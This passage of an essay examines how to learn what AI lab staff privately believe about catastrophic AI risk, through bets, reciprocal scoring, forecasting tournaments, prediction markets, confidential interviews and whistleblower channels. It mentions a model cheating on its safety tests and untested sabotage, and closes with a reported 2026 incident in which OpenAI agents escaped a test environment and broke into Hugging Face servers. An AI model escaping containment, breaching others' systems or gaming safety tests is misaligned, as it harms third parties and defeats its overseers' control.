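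The believer could instead take her money in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. The bet works like a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who could borrow elsewhere at 2% would profit only if she put the chance of doom by 2030 above about 35%. But accepting the bet is poor evidence of belief, because someone with expensive credit-card debt would profit even if she thought the chance was zero.

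Forecasts of disasters that leave survivors are easier to score. If AI killed a tenth of humanity, most forecasters would still be alive to pay or be paid. But a long delay would weaken the incentive, since at 5% interest, $1,000 payable in 2100 is worth about $27 today.

### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed rewarding forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers, which organisers can check within days. They split people with strong forecasting records into two separate teams, and each person earns more the closer her prediction is to the other team's median forecast. If she expects the other team to work hard and get near the truth, her best plan is to look for the truth too.

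Other outcomes are possible. In one of their examples, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Once they agree on any of these numbers, nobody gains by changing alone. The low-effort answers stop being stable if the forecasters know that at least one of them always does the serious work and everyone expects such work to lead to the same number.

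To test the method, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people online in June 2021 and asked them to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as the price of oil and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned participants to three groups and offered each group five prizes of $100. In one group the prizes went to those closest to the actual outcomes, in another to those closest to a panel of 17 *superforecasters* (people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments), and in the third to people drawn at random. The researchers then excluded people who had rushed, failed checks or given illogical answers, which left 1,284.

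Reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring against reality. On a scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.52 with reciprocal scoring, −0.53 with scoring against reality and −0.34 with the lottery. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on a measure that also covered the ranges people gave around their best guesses.

But the superforecasters on the panel were competing to predict the actual outcomes, so the forecasts the reciprocal group was trying to predict were tied to reality. A tournament about extinction has no such panel, because nobody can score its members against the actual outcome.

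The second study was closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams with 22 accurate forecasters between them predicted American deaths from COVID-19, and how 13 policies or bundles of policies would change the number. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Both teams also predicted far too few deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was about 280,000, but the true figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

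### Does reciprocal scoring reward sincerity?

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of the 19 participants in the COVID study admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, even though their careers didn't depend on their answers. They estimated that these reports differed from their true beliefs by only about 15% on average. Some did this because they expected the other team to be biased. Others copied their own team's median because it seemed a good guide to the other team's median, even if it was wrong.

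Suppose an AI researcher believes the risk of catastrophe is 10% but expects the other team's median forecast to be 2%. Under reciprocal scoring, suppose the organisers charge her $10,000 times the squared distance between her forecast and that median. She would expect to lose $64 by reporting 10% and nothing by reporting 2%, so she has a financial incentive to report 2%. Under the squared-error rule, reporting 2% instead of 10% would have raised her expected charge by $64.

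Karger and colleagues' own model makes the problem plain. Their forecaster cares about being close to the truth, with weight *α*, and close to the average forecast, with weight *π*, which the organiser raises by offering a bigger prize. Her best report is

(*α* × her own best estimate + *π* × the average she expects) / (*α* + *π*)

This has the same form as the weighted-average model of public statements, except that the prize replaces the pressure to give a safe answer. With *α* = 1 and *π* = 4, the researcher reports 3.6%, and a larger prize would move her report closer to 2%. Forecasts in the model are honest only because each person expects the others' average to match her own best estimate.

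If everyone on both teams believes 10% but expects the others to say 2%, they will all say 2% and all win the full prize. The organisers will then publish 2% as a unanimous estimate. Staff at safety organisations might instead all say 20%, because each expects the others to say it.

Karger and colleagues hoped to avoid this by recruiting people with known records, whom nobody would expect to be biased. They also wanted large teams, so that private information would spread. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But an employee who has seen confidential test results at a frontier lab knows that the other team will never find them, so the prize gives her a reason to ignore those results, even though they are the evidence outsiders would most like her to use.

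*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed asking each person for her own forecast and for a prediction of other people's forecasts. If the prize depends only on the prediction, she has no financial reason to distort her own forecast, though she isn't rewarded for honesty either. The gap between her two answers would also be useful. If she forecasts 10% and predicts that others will say 2%, she is reporting that she thinks her view is unusual.

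### The tournament of 2022

Organisers first used these ideas on a large scale in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, partly to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. The organisers used reciprocal scoring to reward forecasts on the long-run questions.

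The tournament's organizers published results as medians for each group, which kept individual estimates out of the headlines. But they had to know who the participants were to recruit and pay them, so the tournament was at best confidential, not anonymous. Participants also had to debate one another, which made an unusual estimate harder to keep private than if they had only filled in a form.

A catastrophe, in the tournament's terms, kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median forecasts for AI were:

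| Event | Superforecasters (88 people) | AI experts (about 30) |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among all the experts together. The groups were still far apart after months of argument.

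The gap between superforecasters and AI experts would probably be smaller if everyone had converged on the same safe answer. But each group could have had its own safe answer, with superforecasters wary of sounding gullible and AI experts wary of dismissing their own field. The organisers' background material may also have suggested one, since four of the seven earlier estimates of AI risk it listed were exactly 5%. A familiar number is attractive to anyone trying to guess what others will say, although the superforecasters mostly resisted it.

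The tournament's full report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), compared people's risk estimates with their skill at predicting other participants' forecasts. In both groups, those who predicted others best tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. Better forecasters may see less danger, but the false consensus effect could produce the same pattern, because the score would then reward people for holding typical views. If the median is 2% and people lean towards their own views when they guess others' forecasts, someone who believes 1% will miss by a little and someone who believes 30% may miss by a lot.

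### The expert panel since 2025

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from industry (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). According to *Introducing LEAP*, 20 of them worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

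In the first three surveys, experts from industry gave similar forecasts to other experts. Of 408 comparisons between types of expert, 32 were statistically significant, and about 20 would be expected by chance. This is mild evidence that working in industry doesn't distort forecasts of things like electricity use. But none of the questions in those surveys were about catastrophe, and 20 people spread over five companies are too few to show what lab staff think.

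The panel reached catastrophe in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period:

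| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Splitting the question like this separates beliefs about how fast AI will improve from beliefs about how dangerous it would be. Suppose two researchers both accept the panel's figures for 2100, but one thinks rapid progress is 25% likely and the other 75%. If we ignore anything between the two scenarios, their overall estimates will be 4% and 8%, even though they disagree only about the speed of progress.

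A researcher can think the risk from AI is high and still have high hopes for it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the forecasts for rapid progress include a ten-year increase in life expectancy. A researcher who talks cheerfully in public about curing diseases may be sincerely optimistic, even if she is leaving out her fears.

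Forecasts of other people's opinions are easy to misread, as one of the panel's early results shows. In the first survey, respondents predicted what share of panellists would say in 2030 that reality most resembled the rapid scenario. The average prediction was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A respondent could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and therefore certain that most won't. The institute corrected the wording.

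The panel's question about AGI also depends on a vote. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts forecast when more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists. Their median forecast was 2050, assuming it happens this century. A vote avoids arguments over whether some system meets the definition. But an expert who expects her colleagues to be slow to admit that AGI has arrived should give a later date than the one when she believes it will arrive.

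### How the near-term forecasts have fared

By 2025 the organisers of the 2022 tournament could score 38 of its 172 questions. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
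| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Under the squared-error rule, someone who had said 2.3% would receive a penalty of 0.95 for the Olympiad result, close to the maximum of 1. The experts' forecast of 8.6% would receive a penalty of 0.84.

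Over the full set of questions, the experts were only about as accurate as the other group. Both groups had been too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

Later forecasts of AI progress have also mostly been too low. In spring 2026 the LEAP experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In 2025 the same panel's median forecast was that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. Benjamin Todd reports in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026) that models had reached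 94% by September 2026.

Forecasters in another survey did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that their median forecast was close on four of five benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

These errors are poor evidence that anyone was hiding a belief. Superforecasters, who were chosen for their forecasting records rather than for jobs in AI, underestimated progress by more than the experts did. People can be sincere and well rewarded for accuracy and still be wrong, and they can also change their minds. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, measured on a ten-level scale of technological importance, by about twice as much as experts did.

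In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, so it doesn't show outsiders whose extinction forecasts to trust. Superforecasters' reputations don't settle the matter either. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers acknowledge in *False Dichotomy Alert* that superforecasters earned their reputations on questions whose answers experts thought between 10% and 90% likely, and that nobody had tested their skill on rare catastrophes.

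### Pseudonymous forecasting sites

Websites such as Metaculus let anyone forecast under a username. A lab employee could post a high estimate there without her manager knowing, and build a public track record, which she couldn't do through an anonymous survey. But a single mistake that revealed her identity would link her to everything she had posted under that username.

A site's scoring can also reward insincere forecasts. If only the best score wins a prize, forecasters have a reason to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of some AI disaster this year at 2% and expects her only rival to report 2%. If she also reports 2%, they tie and each has an even chance of the prize. If she reports 1%, she wins whenever the disaster doesn't happen, which she thinks is 98% likely.

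Witkowski's remedy is to award the prize by lottery, with better odds for better scores. With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning could be

½ + ½ × (rival's squared-error penalty − own penalty)

She now has the best chance of winning if she minimises her expected penalty, so she should say 2%. The drawback is that the less accurate forecaster sometimes wins.

The timing of scoring can encourage forecasters to overstate risk, whereas the prospect of extinction encourages them to understate it. A league table for 2027 might include the question "Will AI cause a disaster by 2050?", which can be settled in 2027 only if the disaster has happened. A forecaster who cares only about the 2027 table and reports probability *r* will face a penalty of (1 − *r*)² if the question is settled and no penalty otherwise, so her best report is 100%. Sites can reduce the problem by asking about each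 year separately.

### Markets inside companies

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company, where employees traded on questions such as product launches and sales. The markets' average squared error was as much as 25% lower than that of the companies' own experts.

Traders in Google's markets had an optimism bias, overpricing outcomes that were good for the company. An earlier study of the same markets, by Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, found that this bias was stronger among new employees and when Google's share price was rising. That looks more like enthusiasm than fear of a manager, although trades alone can't separate the two. Staff who own valuable shares in a frontier lab might show the same bias in a market on whether its next model will be safe.

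In Google's internal prediction markets, the optimistic bias shrank as experienced traders bet against it. They could profit because the questions were settled within months. In a market on catastrophe, a pessimist who bet against her colleagues' optimism would lose money every year until the disaster came.

Internal markets also give staff little privacy. The earlier study matched Google employees' trades to where they sat and found that people at nearby desks made similar trades. An employer with such records could also look up who had bet on bad outcomes.

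### Traders with something else at stake

A market price can mislead if traders gain from moving it. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2011) analysed a trader who has private information and also profits if the final price is high. They found that she can sometimes still convey what she knows, but only through a trade that loses her money.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, a lab employee knows whether a new model's early safety tests went well. The model has a 60% chance of meeting its safety target if they did and a 20% chance if they didn't. She moves the market's forecast first, and an outsider with no other information then sets the final figure. If she moves the forecast to a number she doesn't believe, she loses $100 times the squared distance from her belief, as under the squared-error rule. Her shares gain $1 for every percentage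 point in the final figure, so persuading the outsider that the tests went well is worth $40 to her.

If the tests went badly, pretending to believe 60% costs her only $16. The outsider knows this and won't trust a forecast of 60%. A forecast of about 83% would cost her $40 if the tests went badly, which would cancel the gain, but only about $5 if they went well. So if they went well, she forecasts 83%, and the outsider, who understands why, sets the final figure at 60%. The market's final figure is therefore correct, although her own forecast was exaggerated.

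This stops working when the outside stakes are larger. If her shares gained $10 a point, persuading the outsider would be worth $400, while even a forecast of 100% would cost her only $64 if the tests had gone badly, so no trade could prove she was telling the truth.

Chen and colleagues also found that others can lose trust in a trader when they aren't sure whether she has an outside incentive, if that incentive could be large. This is a problem for pseudonymous markets, because hiding a trader's name protects her from her employer but also hides whether she owns the employer's shares.

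The law limits what lab staff can reveal through trading. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's Rule 180.1 forbids people to trade on important non-public information in breach of a duty to keep it confidential. The rule covers event contracts on exchanges that the commission regulates. An employee who knows the results of a secret safety test and bets on the model's release date would risk losing her job and being prosecuted. Securities law similarly restricts trading in her employer's shares, which matters more now that Anthropic's shares are publicly traded.

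A general opinion that AI is dangerous isn't inside information. But a safety researcher's opinion may rest on confidential tests, and she may not want to argue the distinction with a regulator. Play-money sites avoid most of the trading rules, though her confidentiality agreement still applies. If staff obey the law, market prices will leave out much of what they know.

### Questions that divide believers from sceptics

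Forecasters can be rewarded for their answers to short-term questions because somebody will still be around to settle them. These questions are most useful when people who fear catastrophe and people who don't give different answers. Suppose believers give a 60% chance that some warning sign will appear by the end of 2028, and sceptics give 20%. If it appears, the believers' squared-error penalty is 0.16 and the sceptics' is 0.64. An onlooker who thought the two camps equally credible should now assign a 75% probability to the believers' view of AI. If the sign doesn't appear, that probability should be 33%. If the camps had said 60% and 58%, the onlooker would have learned almost nothing from the result.

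Good questions of this kind are hard to find. In 2026 the LEAP panel forecast whether AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave it a 70% chance and experts 62%, so the outcome will be little help in deciding which group to trust on extinction. Superforecasters had been less worried than experts about extinction in 2022.

A question's wording can also exclude an important event. The panel's median forecast was a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

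Short-term questions are less embarrassing to answer than questions about extinction, and a sincere answer can earn money. But the answers reveal only a little about a hidden belief. Suppose a researcher privately puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and thinks a certain warning sign is 80% likely if catastrophe is coming and 30% likely if it isn't. Her honest forecast for the sign is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%. If she tells everyone that the risk is 2%, the forecast consistent with that claim is 31%. At $10,000 per point of Brier score, forecasting 31% instead of 35% would cost her an average of $16.

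## What do AI staff say in confidence to interviewers and reporting channels?

An interviewer can ask for the reasons behind a forecast, which the number alone doesn't show. A researcher who forecasts a 35% chance of some warning sign might reply that she has watched a model cheat on its safety tests, or that most of her team say about 35%. An outsider should give the first answer far more weight.

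Interviewers who promise confidentiality mostly hear opinions from AI staff, while the people who run whistleblowing and incident-reporting channels hear about things that have gone wrong or soon might. In both cases, staff have to trust someone with information that could end their careers.

### What confidentiality makes possible

If a website receives an unsigned message from "a senior researcher at a frontier lab" who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, the writer could be a senior researcher, an intern, a rival's employee or someone outside the industry. A confidential interviewer can check people's jobs before speaking to them and then report how many work at frontier labs without naming them, though readers still have to trust the interviewer.

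Interviewers can ask follow-up questions to clarify vague answers. One respondent to the University College London survey wrote that "we are not ready in terms of safety", and nobody could ask whether this meant extinction. An interviewer could have asked that, and also what evidence would change the respondent's mind, which is hard to answer for someone who is only repeating a colleague's opinion.

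The interviewer, however, knows the speaker's name and often holds a recording of their voice. If each of 25 speakers independently runs a 2% risk of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. One exposure could discourage everyone the interviewer hopes to talk to next.

### Interviews about AI that does AI research

In August and September 2025, Severin Field interviewed researchers about AI systems that could take over AI research. Some people expect such systems to design better successors, which would design even better ones, in an "intelligence explosion". *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies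 and nonprofits.

The 14% who agreed were not typical AI researchers. Field and his co-authors found 15 of them through papers and conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Some of these recommendations and contacts came from a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. The team says it looked for people who disagreed with the others.

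Before each interview, Field read out the terms. Participants could skip any question, review their quotes before publication, and change their answers or withdraw within 48 hours. The team would replace names with numbers, blur identifying details and delete the recordings.

Those promises covered the interviewers, but other organisations also handled the material. The team recorded the calls on Google Meet, and some participants worked for Google DeepMind. It also gave anonymised transcripts to Claude to help classify people's opinions, and some participants worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. There is no sign that either company looked at the material, but a Google DeepMind employee might reasonably hesitate to criticise Google on a Google service.

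An appendix also names the university of one PhD student, although the script included a promise to describe people only by occupation and type of institution. The student may have agreed to this, since participants could ask to be identified. If not, it is a small example of how participants can be re-identified even when the people collecting the data mean well.

Twenty of the 25 participants counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. They mostly feared that it would speed up every other danger, and that governments and the public would have too little time to adapt. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself.

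Every interviewee at a frontier lab reported regular discussions of self-improving AI at work, and several said their leaders encouraged these discussions. Academics were more sceptical of explosive progress and talked about it less. One PhD student said that an academic who raised such ideas risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher thought academics kept quiet for fear of losing funding, though this is second-hand evidence.

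On this subject, the pressure to stay silent seems to be stronger in universities than in the labs. That doesn't contradict Jacob Coxon's account that lab staff speak frankly in private and tone things down for the press. It is also easier to tell a manager that AI will soon improve itself than that it may kill everyone, because the first prediction makes the company's product sound valuable. Some of the more sceptical participants pointed out that labs depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

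Participants offered several explanations for the gap. Lab researchers said they had seen progress first-hand and watched old objections turn out to be wrong. They also said that strong believers tend to leave academia for the labs. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism. Better evidence, self-selection and pressure to conform could all contribute, and a questionnaire that collected only probabilities would not have revealed them. But people often don't know why they hold their beliefs, so the interviews can suggest explanations without showing which one is right.

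The groups were also small, with seven lab researchers and nine academics. Suppose six of the lab researchers and five of the academics held some view. If affiliation made no difference, a gap at least that wide in the same direction would appear 23% of the time. Field and colleagues say they aren't claiming to measure any consensus.

Counting opinions in a conversation also takes judgement. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected labs or governments to keep more and more of the most capable research systems for internal use. In the results section, half of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep such systems internal. The difference may come from how the team treated people with mixed views. Field developed the categories alone, so it is unknown whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way.

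### Gladstone's contacts at the labs

Gladstone AI, a small company that briefs American officials about AI, asked lab staff for probabilities in private conversations. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) sets out the company's proposals. Gladstone produced the report for the US State Department, which did not endorse it. The work took a year and drew on conversations with 200 people, according to Claims Journal (2024). They included government officials, security specialists, people at cloud companies and safety organisations, and "formal and informal contacts" at frontier labs.

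In December 2023 Gladstone quietly asked a handful of frontier researchers how likely it was that the world would end up on a path to an AI catastrophe during 2024. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%. The company had expected them to be below 1%.

No recognised catastrophe occurred in 2024. This counts only slightly against the estimates, because even the person who said 20% thought the year would probably pass safely. Someone who began 2024 thinking the true risk was equally likely to be 12% or 0.1% should still, after a safe year, put the chance that it was 12% at 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.999), or 47%. Such evidence builds up slowly. Even if the risk were 20% a year, the world would have had a 51% chance of getting through 2024, 2025 and 2026 unharmed.

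The wording makes the estimates even harder to judge. If a decision made in 2024 leads to a disaster in 2035, the world was already on the path and the pessimists were right, but nobody could have known at the time. A question about deaths by a certain date would have produced a forecast that could be checked once that date passed.

These figures are much higher than other experts' forecasts. In 2026 the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a 1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even if progress was rapid. Gladstone's contacts may have known something that the panel didn't, or they may have read "path to a catastrophic outcome" very broadly. They were also willing to talk to a company whose business is warning about AI. Gladstone cautioned that the estimates were informal and probably biased.

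The poll is still evidence of what a few people would say in private. It can refute the claim that nobody at a frontier lab saw a serious risk in the near future, but outsiders can't use it to estimate even roughly how many did.

### When a good rating hides a worry

The format of a question can matter as much as a promise of confidentiality. In a 2026 field study at a consulting firm, people gave a favourable rating but later voiced a serious concern in 20% to 41% of sessions. A form that collected only ratings would have recorded these people as satisfied.

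They may have been sincere when they gave the rating, since an employee can be happy with a project overall and still think that one part of it is dangerous. If an AI lab asked its researchers to rate its safety work from one to five, someone who admires her colleagues might give it a four, then mention ten minutes later that nobody has tested the new model for sabotage.

People can also withhold things in interviews. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) describes interviews conducted by AI systems in which people who found the questions uncomfortable often didn't tell the interviewer but reported it in a survey afterwards. If people are too polite to complain to a machine, they are probably no more willing to complain to a human researcher.

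AI interviewers might still suit this field, because busy staff could talk to one at any hour and a survey team could ask hundreds of people for their reasons. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) knew they were talking to a machine and still rated it polite, clear and impartial. But people at the labs would want to know which company ran the model and what it stored. A survey team could combine the formats by asking for a number, asking for the reasons behind it, and then sending a short private form for anything the person preferred not to say aloud.

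### How pilots report their mistakes

Aviation has the best-known system for getting professionals to report danger in confidence. In December 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same area and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the TWA crew.

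The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over the reports and began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of what happened, with a name and telephone number on a detachable strip. NASA keeps the report confidential while an analyst can phone to clear up anything confusing. It then makes the report anonymous by posting the strip back with a date stamp, keeping no record of the name, and removing details that could identify the people involved.

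If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, she can use the stamped strip to avoid the fine or suspension, provided that she reported the event within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and it binds only the FAA, not her airline.

NASA has received more than two million of these reports. It publishes reports in a searchable database, along with alerts and a monthly newsletter on recurring problems. But NASA warns readers not to infer from the database how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. A hundred reports about a confusing runway show that at least some pilots find it confusing, but not that it is worse than a runway with ten reports, where pilots may be less inclined to write in.

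An AI version would face some problems that NASA doesn't. Many thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes, so a report without names could have come from any of them. Only a few companies train frontier models, and perhaps four people saw the test result that worries the person reporting it. If NASA's analysts removed enough detail to protect her, readers might learn little more than that an AI system behaved badly somewhere. Immunity from a regulator would also help her less than it helps a pilot, because she mostly fears her employer.

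### Channels open to AI staff

By late 2026 people at AI labs could choose between several places to take a concern.

| Channel | Who receives the report | What staff can raise | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, outside the lab | State attorney general or a federal authority | Breaches of the law and, for some staff, certain catastrophic dangers | Ban on retaliation |
| California's SB 53, inside the lab | The lab | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Anonymous submission |
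| EU AI Office's whistleblower tool | The regulator | Suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act | Anonymous two-way messages |
| AI Whistleblower Initiative | An independent nonprofit | Questions about whether a worry is serious | Anonymous advice from experts |
| Labs' own policies | The lab | Breaches of law or company policy | The company's promise |

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, has the most detailed rules. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report a breach of the law to the authorities. Breaches include a materially false or misleading statement by a large developer about catastrophic risks from its models. An employee who knows that her company's reassuring public statement contradicts its own tests can therefore tell the attorney general, but the law doesn't protect her if she tells a newspaper.

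Staff who report a danger that breaks no law have narrower protection. They must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and LawAI thinks a court may have to decide whom this covers. The danger must also be "specific and substantial", and a single incident must have the potential to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The danger must also involve the model helping to make weapons such as biological ones, committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

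California's AI law does not extend its whistleblower protections to contractors, although labs often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) is also critical, but credits the law with giving staff a secure reporting channel and making companies display employees' rights at work.

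Large developers must let covered staff report anonymously inside the company. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to the board. An anonymous reporter can therefore find out whether anybody acted, and directors hear about worries that a manager might prefer to hide. These requirements applied to few companies at first. LawAI noted that in January 2026 OpenAI was the only developer publicly known to meet the law's definition of "large", which requires more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with a very large amount of computing power.

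LawAI also found that an employee may use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she also has "reasonable cause" to believe it. If she reports an honest hunch and her name leaks, she may have no claim under that part of the law. The maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, which is trivial for such a company, though an employee can also sue for damages.

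The outside channel depends on the official who reads the report. According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, the attorney general's office announced that it was hiring an AI expert. American insiders might instead take their worries to Europe. *SB 53* exempts reports by covered employees from public-records requests, so journalists and employers can't use those requests to obtain them.

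The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable models, opened its reporting tool in November 2025. People can write in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving a name. Officials can therefore ask anonymous sources for more detail, as they could with confidential ones, but they still can't be sure who is answering. When the tool opened, the European Commission said that legal protection against retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act would not begin until August 2026.

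An insider often doesn't know whether a worry is worth reporting. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin nonprofit, lets staff ask independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential details. An engineer could ask whether skipping a certain kind of test is normal before deciding whether to risk reporting it. The experts can correct false alarms as well as confirm real ones, but they can judge only what the insider feels able to tell them.

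The labs also have their own reporting policies. OpenAI published one in 2024 and offers an anonymous hotline. Anthropic promised in its safety framework to give staff an anonymous way to report suspected breaches of it. These channels can lead to quick fixes because the people who receive the report can change the model, but they are the hardest to trust when the complaint is about those people.

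Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Few people would take that risk, and a truth-serum payment of $17 would hardly change their decision. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, so he has a stake in the argument for stronger protection, but this doesn't affect how much Kokotajlo risked.

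There appear to be no public figures on how many AI staff use these channels or how much they trust them. The first will probably come from California, where the attorney general must begin publishing yearly summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

None of these channels collects probability estimates. A researcher who privately puts the chance of extinction at 20% because of general arguments about superintelligence has no incident to report and has probably seen no breach of the law, while a colleague who puts it at 1% may have watched a manager delete an alarming test result. The number of reports would therefore be a poor measure of how worried the staff are. Officials will also never hear through these channels from a safety researcher who has come to think the danger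 is exaggerated.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

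CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company has not published the specific reasons.

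The three researchers answered in a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns to a news site about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They added that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access, and said current staff were now afraid to speak up.

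Each also gave a separate explanation. Korbak said a manager told him, without putting it in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting work and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

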